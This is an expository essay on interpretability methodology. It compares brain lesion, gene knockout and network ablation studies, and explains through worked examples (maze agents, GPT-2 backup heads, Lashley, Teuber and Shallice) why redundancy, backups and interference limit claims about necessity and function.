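# Lessons from Lesion Studies for Ablation Claims about RL Agents and Reward Models

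## Lesions, knockouts and ablations, and the claims drawn from them

Ablation is the removal of one component's contribution to a trained neural network. Researchers set the component's value to zero or replace it with another value, then run the network again. They try to work out what the network depends on from how its behavior changes. Neuroscientists have drawn this kind of inference from injured brains since the nineteenth century, and geneticists draw it from animals with a disabled gene. AI researchers now apply the method to agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and to reward models, which supply a reward by scoring what another AI system does.

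*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on an agent that navigates mazes it can see only in part. The agent has an internal memory, its hidden state, which it updates at every step. With a blank memory, it typically needed about 250 steps in a new maze to find the goal and settle into a steady route. When the researchers started it with the hidden state of an agent that had already settled, it needed about 50. Certain directions in the hidden state (weighted combinations of its numbers) varied closely with the shape of the route. When the researchers replaced only those directions in the loaded memory with random noise, the agent again needed about 250 steps. When they kept those directions and randomised everything else, it still needed only 50.

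Li and colleagues call the directions "the necessary drivers of navigation success", but "necessary" fits badly because the agent with the scrambled memory still settled on a route. It took as long as an agent with no memory, presumably because it explored the maze and filled its memory again. The step counts plainly show that the noise wiped out a head start. A bolder inference would be that the agent normally keeps its knowledge of the route in these directions, or even that they form a map of the maze.

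### Damage to brains, genes and networks

A lesion is damage to brain tissue, usually permanent. In a lesion study, researchers look at what a person or animal with such damage can no longer do, and infer what the lost tissue contributed. The patient H.M., a famous case, lost much of his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus, to surgery and afterwards could barely form new memories. The psychologist Brenda Milner and colleagues inferred that the hippocampus is crucial to forming them. In *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) say the method's strength is its causal direction, from damage to deficit. They also call it only quasi-experimental. A patient may have had small, unnoticed strokes before the lesion that explain part of the deficit, and the brain adapts after an injury.

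In a gene knockout, geneticists disable a gene in an organism's DNA, usually from the start of its life, and compare the organism with others that carry a working copy. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, gives "knockout" as another name for ablation, but the likeness is loose. A knockout organism develops without the gene, whereas a network is ablated after training and its weights stay as they were. A network trained from scratch without the part would be a closer match. Engineers do run that experiment, and they also call it an "ablation study". *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) points out that such studies often serve to justify a design choice by showing that a new module improves performance. Ablation that probes the internal structure of a finished network is more like a lesion study.

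In lesion, knockout and ablation studies, researchers compare the behaviour of a system that is missing a part with that of an intact system, and attribute the difference to the missing part. This comparison is far cleaner in networks than in brains. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's variables with perfect precision. They can run the same network on the same input with and without the ablation, with no hidden damage such as a stroke to confound the result, and they can undo the ablation afterwards.

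The results are still hard to interpret. Researchers have lesioned artificial networks for decades. In 1991, Hinton and Shallice reproduced errors like those of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder, in small networks. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) tests whether damaged language models show the symptoms of human aphasia. It treats the resulting pattern of errors as "a controlled stress test of model behavior" and does not infer a component's normal function from it.

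### What researchers ablate

The part of an agent that chooses actions is its policy, and when a neural network does the choosing it is a policy network. At each time step *t* it receives an observation *o* and gives a probability to each available action. A recurrent policy also has a hidden state *h*, which it updates from the last hidden state and the new observation:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t)), with the action drawn from π(· | o(t), h(t)).

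The hidden state is separate from the environment state, which is the situation the agent faces, such as its position in the maze. Li and colleagues altered only the hidden state.

Many agents also compute a value estimate, a prediction of how much reward is still to come. It is typically used during training to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. Language models may have something similar. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "value neurons", which the researchers located with a probe, a small predictor trained on the model's internal activity.

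A reward model takes in a piece of behaviour, often a chatbot's answer, and returns a single score *r*. Its training data usually consist of comparisons, in which a person saw two answers, A and B, and picked the better one. In the standard setup the model's scores imply a probability that a person would pick A,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

and training adjusts the network so that the actual choices become more probable. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. An ablation that lowers every score by the same amount therefore leaves every preference intact, however dramatic the drop looks.

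In any of these networks, researchers may ablate units or features. A unit is a single neuron, channel or attention head. In an image-processing network, a channel is the grid of values that one learned filter produces across the picture. In a language model, an attention head moves information between positions in the text. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers instead work with features, which are directions in the network's activity that track some property of the input. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activity from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the resulting list is not unique. Another autoencoder trained on the same network may divide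 the activity differently, so a claim about "the goal feature" is partly a claim about the autoencoder.

Removing a unit or feature always means putting some value in its place. Three choices are common:

- Zero ablation sets the value to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average value over many inputs.
- Resampling ablation uses the value that the component had on another input.

Researchers disagree about which replacement value is safest for ablation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) favors a value from another input, because zeros and means can create conditions that don't normally occur in the network. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) uses zero because means gave more variable results.

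The basic measurement is the same whatever the choice. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write it as the intact network's score on some measure of the behaviour minus the same network's score on the same input with the component's value replaced.

### Four claims about one agent

A difference between two scores can prompt quite different claims, as a second maze agent illustrates. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that was rewarded in training for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels are active at the cheese's location.

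| Claim | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | This intervention changed this behaviour on these inputs. | Replacing the values of the eleven channels changed the agent's preferred move in these mazes. |
| Use | The intact system relies on this component when it produces the behaviour. | The undisturbed agent relies on the channels when it walks to the cheese. |
| Necessity | The system cannot produce the behaviour without this component. | Without the channels, the agent cannot navigate to the cheese. |
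| Function | The component computes or contributes this in particular. | The channels encode where the cheese is. |

The evidence for the effect claim is direct. Mini and colleagues took 200 mazes and looked at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. When they replaced the eleven channels' values with those from a maze with the cheese in a different place, the agent's most probable move changed in 40% of cases. The effect looks tiny on another measure, as a similar swap shifted the action probabilities by an average of only 1.26% over every open square of 30 mazes. Both numbers are correct, so anyone making an effect claim has to specify the behaviour and the inputs.

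When the replacement values came from a different maze with the cheese in the *same* place, the agent's preferred move changed in only 11% of cases. If any disturbance of these channels were enough to disrupt the agent, both swaps should have disrupted it to a similar degree. The difference suggests that the agent uses the cheese location encoded in these channels. However, the same-location swap still had some effect, and Mini and colleagues accept that the channels also affect behaviour in other ways.

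Merely finding the location in the channels would have shown much less. Hu and colleagues distinguish between information that an observer can decode from a network's activity and information that the rest of the network uses. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a possible example of information that can be decoded but isn't used. The researchers could decode the positions of the agent and goal from a language model moving about a grid, but swapping activity at a single layer did not easily steer its moves. They suspect that the information is spread over many layers.

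Necessity is where wording and evidence most often part company. Mini and colleagues do not claim it for their channels, and their results count against it. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than editing the channels did, which led them to conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits they had not found. (Hand-made edits may also be a poor imitation of the channels' natural values.) Elsewhere the word is looser. Barez and colleagues count a circuit as necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and define a necessity score:

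necessity = 1 − (average performance after ablation / average performance when intact).

Suppose an intact agent reaches the cheese in 90 mazes out of 100 and an ablated one in 45. The score of 0.5 indicates a large effect, but the ablated agent's 45 successes refute the claim that the agent cannot find cheese without the component. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that strict necessity is often hard to achieve, partly because networks have redundant pathways.

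A necessity claim can also be true and explain very little. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the active neurons in one layer of agents that play the video game Pong "necessary and sufficient", because removing them reduces play to the level of random moves and keeping only them barely hurts it. But if the remaining neurons are silent, removing the active ones leaves the later layers with almost no input, so any agent's play would collapse, whatever those neurons compute.

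The remaining claim, and the one people usually want, is about function. Mini and colleagues describe their channels as part of a "goal representation". They also recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracted the difference as the agent ran. The agent often behaved as though the cheese were not there. It would do so if it no longer detected the cheese, or if it detected the cheese but gave it no weight. If anything, the close match with behaviour in a cheese-free maze favours lost detection, which would mean that "goal" overstates what the researchers removed.

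Neuroscientists have the same trouble with the hippocampus, which they have linked to episodic memory, spatial navigation, novelty detection and imagining scenes, among much else. Genon and colleagues call these behavioural functions. They use "operation-function" for the computation that the region performs in all of them, which nobody observes directly. To identify this operation in a network, Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the supposed operation in advance and predict which internal quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

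### From Broca to Lashley

The inference from damage to function grew out of a dispute about whether the brain has specialised parts. In 1824 the French physiologist Pierre Flourens argued that the cerebral cortex works as a unity, a position that *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* traces through the following century. The best-known evidence against it came in 1861, when the surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had understood speech but could say little beyond the syllable "tan", and found damage in the left frontal lobe. Carl Wernicke later described patients with damage further back who spoke fluently but understood poorly. He also saw that what a region appears to do depends on its connections to distant regions, a complication that Genon and colleagues stress. A public debate in 1881 between Friedrich Goltz, who doubted localisation, and David Ferrier, who defended it,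 seemed to settle the matter in Ferrier's favour.

The American psychologist Karl Lashley reopened the question by destroying pieces of rats' cortex that differed in size and position, then testing how well the animals remembered or learned habits such as the route through a maze. Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, reported that in some experiments the loss of memory grew in proportion to the injury and was, "within wide limits, independent of the location of the injury". The speed of learning some new habits followed the same rule. Liggieri (2026), in *The Influence of “Background Theories”*, describes the two principles that Lashley drew from such results in a 1929 book. The law of mass action says that the deficit depends on the amount of tissue lost. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* explains equipotentiality as the capacity of intact parts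 of the brain to carry out functions lost with other parts.

Lashley saw that the memory result could be explained in more than one way. The cells responsible for a habit might be scattered evenly through the cortex, or there might be no specialised cells. Specialised regions could also produce a deficit that grows with lesion size, because a rat can find its way by sight, touch and smell, and a larger lesion is likely to damage more of these. Counting wrong turns could also miss a severe injury. By Lashley's own account, a rat with an injured cerebellum might roll through the maze and still follow the correct path. Gruevska (2022), in *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?*, recounts how the Dutch physiologist Frederik Buytendijk doubted that maze learning could support claims about intelligence, and repeated the experiments in 1931 to see for himself.

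Harvard University's short biography *Karl Lashley* describes Lashley's views as "now considered too extreme", but adds that psychologists widely accept that memories are not stored in a single place. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* similarly says the experiments supported the idea that memory depends on circuits working together.

Lashley's work on rats suggests that the damage from ablating a network may depend on how much the researcher removes and have little to do with which part. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend a comparison with random components of the same size. When Mini and colleagues made this comparison, the swap shifted action probabilities by 1.26% in the cheese-tracking channels and by 0.54% in eleven random channels, so it did matter which channels were swapped. But the cheese-tracking channels also had more influence than random ones when the cheese's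 location stayed the same (0.88% against 0.60%). Mini and colleagues suspect that their selection favoured channels with a strong influence on the agent's actions in general.

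## What removing one part can and cannot prove

When researchers swapped the values of the maze agent's cheese-tracking channels, its moves changed. To get from that observation to a claim about how the undisturbed agent finds cheese, they need premises that the swap does not test. For a component A, the argument from a deficit runs roughly as follows:

- Observation: performance fell after the ablation of A.
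- Clean removal: the ablation took away A's contribution and left the other parts working as before.
- Deficit implies use: if performance falls when only A is missing, A was helping to produce the behaviour.
- Conclusion: the intact system uses A to produce the behaviour.

Researchers also argue in the other direction, concluding that a system wasn't using A because removing A caused no deficit. This requires the converse premise, that if the system had been using A, it would have done worse without it. To say what A does, they usually also assume that its function is whatever the system does worse when A is removed.

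*Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* explains why brain surgeons have to be careful about what they infer from symptoms. Before an operation for epilepsy or a tumour, they may briefly disable a site with electrical stimulation and watch for a symptom such as trouble speaking. If the symptom appears, they try to spare the site. But the patient may still have trouble speaking afterwards, because speech may also depend on the sites they cut. Surgeons could guarantee that the operation won't cause the symptom only if they knew every site whose loss causes it and spared them all. They also can't safely infer which site is damaged from the symptom alone. A patient with Broca's aphasia has damage somewhere in the speech system, but not necessarily in Broca's area.

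### Two units and three losses

A system with two units, A and B, is enough to show how the premises fail. Let performance run from 0 (the behaviour is gone) to 1 (the behaviour is intact), and let L be the loss of performance after an ablation. A researcher can measure three losses: L_A with only A removed, L_B with only B removed, and L_AB with both removed. The interaction between the units is

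I = L_A + L_B − L_AB.

If each unit independently contributes half of the behaviour, the losses are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so I = 0. If either unit is enough, only removing both destroys the behaviour, so the losses are 0, 0 and 1, and I = −1. If the behaviour needs both units, removing either or both destroys it, so the losses are 1, 1 and 1, and I = +1.

| How the system works | L_A | L_B | L_AB | I | Premise that fails |
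|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: each unit does half the work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Redundancy: either unit suffices | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Use implies deficit |
| Backup: B acts only when A is gone | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Clean removal, and so use implies deficit |
| Joint necessity: the behaviour needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | Deficit names the function |
| Interference: B disrupts the output and A cancels B | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Deficit implies use |

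Redundancy and backup give identical losses. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at B in the intact system, where a redundant unit is active and a backup is idle. If B is a backup, its null result is correct because the intact system doesn't use B, but the null result for A is misleading.

When two units, A and B, are jointly necessary, ablating either one correctly shows that the system uses it. But the size of the loss doesn't measure that unit's share of the work. Removing either one eliminates 100% of the performance, and the shares can't add up to 200%. Suppose A holds the position of the cheese and B the position of the agent. A researcher who ablated only A would see that the agent no longer reaches the cheese, and might label A the navigator even though navigation also requires B.

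In the interference case, unit B adds noise to the output and unit A cancels it. Ablating A alone makes the system fail, but the system works perfectly with both units removed. A therefore contributes nothing to the behaviour itself, and it is false that the system cannot work without A. One could still say that the intact system relies on A, because B's noise has to be cancelled.

Rearranging the formula gives I = L_A − (L_AB − L_B), which is the loss from removing A while B is present minus the added loss from removing A after B is gone. A negative I means that removing A does more damage when B is absent, as expected when one part backs up the other. For example, if B is a backup that restores only 70% of the performance when A is removed, then L_A = 0.3, L_B = 0 and L_AB = 1, so I = −0.7.

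A positive I is harder to interpret, because it also appears whenever performance reaches a floor. If removing either unit alone reduces an agent to random moves, removing the other as well can't make it worse, however the two are related. The word "redundancy" adds to the confusion. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports ablations in a model of single-cell biology, where the effect of removing two features together averaged 0.74 of the sum of their separate effects. For three features from the same biological pathway the ratio was 0.59, and removing the third after the other two usually added almost nothing. The paper calls this redundancy because the features' effects overlap, and I is positive because the joint loss is smaller than the sum. But when one part can stand in for another, the joint loss is *larger* than the sum.

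### Causes that hide each other

Philosophers call redundancy among causes overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a stock example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Mueller sets the example against the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973. On that theory, one event depends causally on another if it would have happened with the other but not without it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so the breaking depends on neither, though hardly anyone would deny that the rocks broke the bottle. A single ablation applies Lewis's test to a network, so it misses a part's contribution when another part would have produced the same behaviour alone.

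In Mueller's version for networks, two neurons each push a third close to its maximum. Removing one barely lowers the third neuron's activity, so a search through single neurons would miss both. The two might even respond to different things, one to geographical terms and the other to political terms, and still always be active together on a narrow set of questions about countries. More varied inputs would activate one without the other, which is one reason Mueller wants researchers to use diverse data.

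It is less clear how often this happens. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Mueller also concedes that when several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so single ablations will usually find each of them. But Mueller argues that some kinds of information may be stored redundantly more often than others, so the components that researchers miss would not be a random sample.

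Backups correspond to what philosophers call preemption. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Her throw is the cause, although Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without it. Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the primary component in such a case and miss only the backup. That is true when the backup is partial, but with a perfect backup L_A is also zero, so single ablations miss both components.

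The language model GPT-2 small has partial backups for some of its attention heads. Three heads help it supply "Mary" in a sentence about Mary and John where John gives a drink to someone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the model's margin in favour of "Mary" by only 0.28 from a starting value of 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects, so I is negative. A researcher who ablated only the three heads would have detected their contribution but badly underestimated it.

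Gong and colleagues also prove that any method that inspects units one at a time in the intact network can miss a backup. In their example, a dormant backup and an irrelevant unit have the same activity and the same influence on the output when changed slightly, and neither affects the output when ablated alone. The two units behave differently only after the primary unit is removed.

Ablation can also miss a component near the start of a chain, because A can strongly affect B, and B the output, while ablating A leaves the output unchanged. Mueller illustrates this with another borrowed story, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survived by ducking, and ducked because of the boulder, but would also have survived had there been no boulder. Mueller found a practical example in Pythia 70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had identified a feature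 that promotes the next item in a list, but their method looked for effects on the final output and found no inputs to the feature. By measuring effects on the feature itself, Mueller found a chain leading to it, which runs from detectors for particular numbers to detectors for sequences of numbers and then for increasing sequences.

### The number of joint tests

The natural way to account for redundancy is to ablate units in combination. With *n* units there are *n* single ablations, n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and 2ⁿ − 1 combinations in all.

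| Units | Single ablations | Pairs | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 11 (the cheese-tracking channels) | 11 | 55 | 2,047 |
| 128 (every channel in that layer) | 128 | 8,128 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Testing every pair of units is often feasible, but it can miss redundancy among three or more. If any one of three units can produce the behaviour, removing one or two of them causes no loss, and the effect appears only when all three are removed. More generally, with *k* interchangeable units, the behaviour persists until all *k* are removed. Zero loss from every single ablation is therefore consistent with a network that ignores all the tested units or one that depends heavily on them.

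Researchers have several ways to avoid testing every combination of components. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set of components step by step. Neuroscientists have borrowed the Shapley value from game theory, as in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*. A region's Shapley value is its average contribution across combinations of the other regions. Gong and colleagues start from a set of components already known to matter. They measure the effect of ablating every other component, first with that set present and then with it removed, and rank the components by how much the effect grows when the set is removed. The number of runs then rises only in proportion to the number of components. In GPT-2 small, this ranking put a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the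 best ranking based on the intact network alone.

The method depends on a good starting set. When Gong and colleagues removed three other heads, matched to the original three by how much damage their removal caused, the figure fell to 40%, which is below chance.

Failing to find a backup circuit does not prove that none exists. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers identified the connections that four language models use to tell living things from objects, deleted them, and ran the search again on what remained. The second search recovered almost nothing. This makes a compact backup circuit unlikely, but the researchers acknowledge that a backup could still be spread over a much larger set of connections or appear only with different data.

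### The howling radio

Even if a researcher has shown that the system has no backup for part A and that removing A reliably destroys the behaviour, they still don't know what A contributed to it.

The British psychologist Richard Gregory argued in 1961 that a symptom caused by removing a part doesn't show that the part normally suppresses it. He had first raised the point at an early meeting on machine intelligence. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, he explains it with a radio. Removing a component may make the radio howl, but that doesn't make the component a howl suppressor. He thought neurologists often made this mistake when a symptom followed the loss of some tissue. Removal leaves "a modified total system", in which each remaining part works differently because its surroundings have changed.

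Gregory disputes both the assumption that removing a part leaves the rest working normally and the assumption that the resulting deficit reveals the part's function. For instance, the missing component might have set an amplifier's operating voltage, and the howl comes from the amplifier oscillating at the wrong voltage. Similarly, suppose that one unit in a game-playing agent supplies a steady background value that a later layer needs in order to work in its normal range. Without it, the later layer's outputs all shift in the same direction and the agent walks left until it hits a wall. Calling it an "anti-left" unit would accurately describe the effect of removing it but explain very little about its role in the intact agent.

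Gregory's argument is easy to overstate. He accepted that, very broadly, vision and memory have their places in the brain. An engineer with a circuit diagram can also learn a good deal from a radio's howl, because the diagram shows which faults would produce it. Researchers who study artificial networks are closer to the engineer than to the neurologist, since they can check whether a part was removed cleanly, while a neurologist has to assume it was. But unlike the engineer, they usually have no diagram explaining what each component is for.

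### Necessary and sufficient

An ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, and it is usually paired with a test of whether the component is sufficient. Barez and colleagues define a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. To test this, researchers typically run the network on an input that lacks the relevant information, paste in the component's value from an input that has it, and see whether the behaviour returns. The rest of the network stays active during this test, so a component can pass it without meeting the definition. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use "sufficient" even more loosely, for an intervention that shifts the output on average.

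In the two-unit system, neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. If either unit alone can produce the behaviour, A is sufficient but not necessary, because restoring A to a system with neither unit brings the behaviour back, while removing A from the intact system changes nothing. If the behaviour needs both units, A is necessary but not sufficient. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a more general version for a simplified network. The result of pasting in a value depends on how much the component differs between two inputs, whereas the result of an ablation depends on its value on one of them. Without further assumptions, neither quantity limits the other.

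Joshi and colleagues conclude that researchers who change a behaviour by changing a component's activity have found a way to control that behaviour, but not necessarily "the mechanism" behind it. Other components may control the behaviour equally well, and the network may not need this one to produce it.

Mueller recommends that researchers run both tests and keep a component if it passes either. Ablation would then find the units that are jointly necessary, and pasting would find the redundant ones. But pasting can also pick up components that the network doesn't normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a case from Makelov and colleagues in which the pasted direction combined two parts, one that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and another that could change the output but was normally inactive. Together they carried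 the signal along a route that was inactive before the intervention, and the answer changed as the experimenters had hoped.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how hard it is to establish necessity. Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which rises from association to intervention to counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in this very case if something had been different. They place necessity on the top rung and consider claims there largely unverifiable without further supervision. This seems too strict for ablations in a frozen network. Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that the network's output is deterministic for a given input and intervention, so a researcher can run the same input without A and observe the result.

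If removing A changes the output on every input tested, the network needs A *while everything else stays the same*. This is true of A in the interference example, but the network works without A once B is also gone.

### What published papers disclose

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers rarely state which premises of this kind they depend on. They borrow a distinction from econometrics between validation and identification. A validation metric, such as the size of an ablation effect, measures what changed after an intervention. An identification assumption is a condition under which that change supports the causal claim. For example, when researchers paste in activity, they may be assuming that the chosen components account for every causal route to the behaviour and that the paste does not activate a dormant one. When they ablate a concept decoded from the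 network, they assume that the network stores it in one place and that the ablation removes all of it. These assumptions are largely the same as the premises about redundancy, backup and clean removal.

Lin and Liu checked whether ten interpretability papers state such assumptions. The papers, several of them prominent, came from four lines of research, and a single coder searched the text of each. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None included a test that could have refuted an assumption, though three included some sensitivity analysis. Five presented a validation metric as causal support without separately stating the assumptions that would justify this, and three more did so with caveats. The remaining two, which did separate the metric from the assumptions, were both mainly about how such methods fail.

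Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers independently. Again they found no dedicated section on assumptions, and they counted between 19 and 26 papers that substituted a metric for an assumption, depending on how they settled the coders' disagreements. This larger audit is much weaker evidence. The coders saw only the title, the abstract and details such as the venue and year, which would rarely reveal a section on assumptions, so finding none was close to inevitable. The coders also agreed on only 57% of the papers when judging how fully each disclosed its assumptions. Corrected for chance, their agreement was a kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect. The ten-paper audit is better evidence that the omission occurs in well-known work, but its sample was hand-picked, so it can't show how common the omission is, as Lin and Liu accept.

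They propose that a paper making a causal claim should do five things:

- say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only reports an association;
- name the strategy that supports a causal claim;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each;
- for each core assumption, run a test that could refute it, show how the conclusions change when it is violated, or state what finding would count against it;
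- discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu anticipate the complaint that authors would fill such a section with boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers learn to tell real tests from checklists. For ablation studies, the fourth item would matter most. Ablating pairs of components, or searching again after the first removal, takes longer than writing "we assume no redundancy" and might change the conclusion.

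Joshi and colleagues studied a related problem, the wording of claims. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and had language models place each claim's method and wording on Pearl's ladder. In 53.5% of the claims that they could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. In a typical case, a paper described an experiment with pasted activity as showing what a component "encodes". Some of this is convention, since people who write "the circuit" may mean only the circuit they found. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims that rested on such phrases alone, the share fell to 47%.

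Seven language models classified the claims separately and agreed moderately well, but they were trained on much of the same literature and could share its habits. Joshi and colleagues had 43 claims checked against the original papers, and 84% needed no correction. They stress that the result concerns how a reader might interpret the wording and doesn't show that the findings are unreliable.

### What an effect claim needs

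Much of this criticism does not apply to a plain claim about an effect, such as "Setting these eleven channels to zero lowered the success rate in these mazes." The researcher controlled the only difference between the conditions compared. The claim is not about how the intact agent works, so redundancy, backups and interference cannot make it false. Likewise, if a radio howls when a component is taken out, that is good evidence that removing the component makes that radio howl. Joshi and colleagues draw a similar line. If intervening at some point in a language model changes how often it refuses requests, researchers may say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not yet that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will withstand new attempts to get round it.

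An effect claim does need enough runs. Asiaee treats it as an average over a specified population of inputs and a specified population of interventions, which researchers estimate from a sample. For a score between 0 and 1, the number of independent runs that guarantees a margin of error ε with confidence 1 − δ is

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating a rate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 runs. With 200 mazes, the margin of error is almost ten points. The maze agent's two swap results, 40% and 11%, differ by more than their margins of error can explain if each comes from 200 independent mazes.

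The formula applies only if the researcher fixed the number of runs in advance and tested one component. A researcher who checks the result repeatedly and stops when it looks good, or who scans many components and reports the most impressive result, needs wider margins. With the simplest correction, a scan of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads needs 1,732 runs per head for the same five-point margin.

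The choice of intervention can matter more than the sample size. Asiaee compared a small network that recognises handwritten digits with a compressed version of it, swapping internal values between pairs of images in both. The two networks agreed about 98% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, and about 56% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both estimates are sound, but they measure agreement under different interventions. Asiaee adds that a narrow margin of error doesn't guarantee that the researcher picked a measure that captures the causal structure of interest.

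A writer can easily slip back into a stronger claim when describing what was removed. "Removing the agent's goal lowered the success rate in these mazes" may report exactly the same runs as the sentence about the eleven channels, but it also makes a function claim, that those channels were the agent's goal, which the drop in the success rate does not support.

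## When selective damage is evidence of separate mechanisms

Damage to a network often makes it worse at many things, so a drop in one score is weak evidence about what the damaged component was for. Researchers therefore look for selective damage. In a single dissociation, a lesion or ablation impairs one task and spares another. In a double dissociation, damage to component A impairs task 1 and spares task 2, while damage to component B does the reverse.

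The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the double dissociation in 1955, and *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) reconstructs his reasoning. Damage to both temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. Even if the same damage leaves touch intact, Teuber argued, this doesn't show that the temporal lobes are specifically visual, because sight might simply be easier to disrupt. Lashley had seen something similar in rats. A lesion of more than 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed the habit of running a complex maze, while lesions of up to 50% left the habit of running a simpler maze unaffected. Teuber therefore wanted a second lesion, in a different place, that impaired touch and spared sight.

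### Difficulty and the reverse pattern

Suppose two tasks draw on one shared capacity, which is 100 in the intact system. Task 1 needs 80 and task 2 needs 40. A lesion that lowers the capacity to 60 prevents task 1 but leaves task 2 unimpaired, although nothing in the system is specific to either task. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice calls such a result a resource artefact. His example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, which is little evidence that the brain has a separate system for reading rare words.

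If the capacity falls further, to 30, both tasks fail. Task 2 never fails while task 1 survives, because task 1 needs a capacity of 80 and task 2 needs only 40. A second lesion that disrupts task 2 but spares task 1 therefore rules out the explanation that task 1 is simply harder.

Two patients with memory disorders show how much the second case can matter. H.M., who could barely form new memories after surgery, could still repeat six digits in order. In the 1960s most psychologists thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. H.M. fitted this theory, since long-term memory would need everything that short-term memory needs and more. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Shallice described K.F. After a head injury, K.F. could recall only the first of two spoken digits but learned new pairs of words normally. When Warrington first mentioned the case, Shallice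 replied that it was theoretically impossible. The case persuaded psychologists to take seriously a route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store for spoken material.

Shallice later found a case where the argument fails. Both tasks again depend on a single capacity, but scores fall gradually with damage. Performance on task 1 holds up under moderate damage and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily.

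| | Capacity left | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact system | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Patient A | 60 | 95 | 60 |
| Patient B | 20 | 5 | 20 |

Patient A does much better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B does better on task 2 than on task 1. This looks like a double dissociation, but patient B is simply more severely damaged and does worse than patient A on both tasks. To exclude a single capacity, a researcher has to compare the patients on each task. If L(A,1) is the loss on task 1 after damage to A, the results need to satisfy

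L(A,1) > L(B,1) and L(B,2) > L(A,2).

A single capacity cannot produce this crossover if having more of it never makes performance worse, because the patient with more of it left would do at least as well on both tasks.

### Explanations that survive a double dissociation

A crossover rules out a single shared capacity, but it doesn't establish two separate systems, because the tasks may still share most of their parts. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, challenges the inference to separate modules with a pair of tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely. Two tasks may even share every part, if task 1 relies more heavily on one part and task 2 on another. Davies also cites Shallice's example of two people with blind spots in different places, each of whom can see where the other can't. They form a perfect double dissociation, but nobody would conclude that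 the visual system has a separate module for each place.

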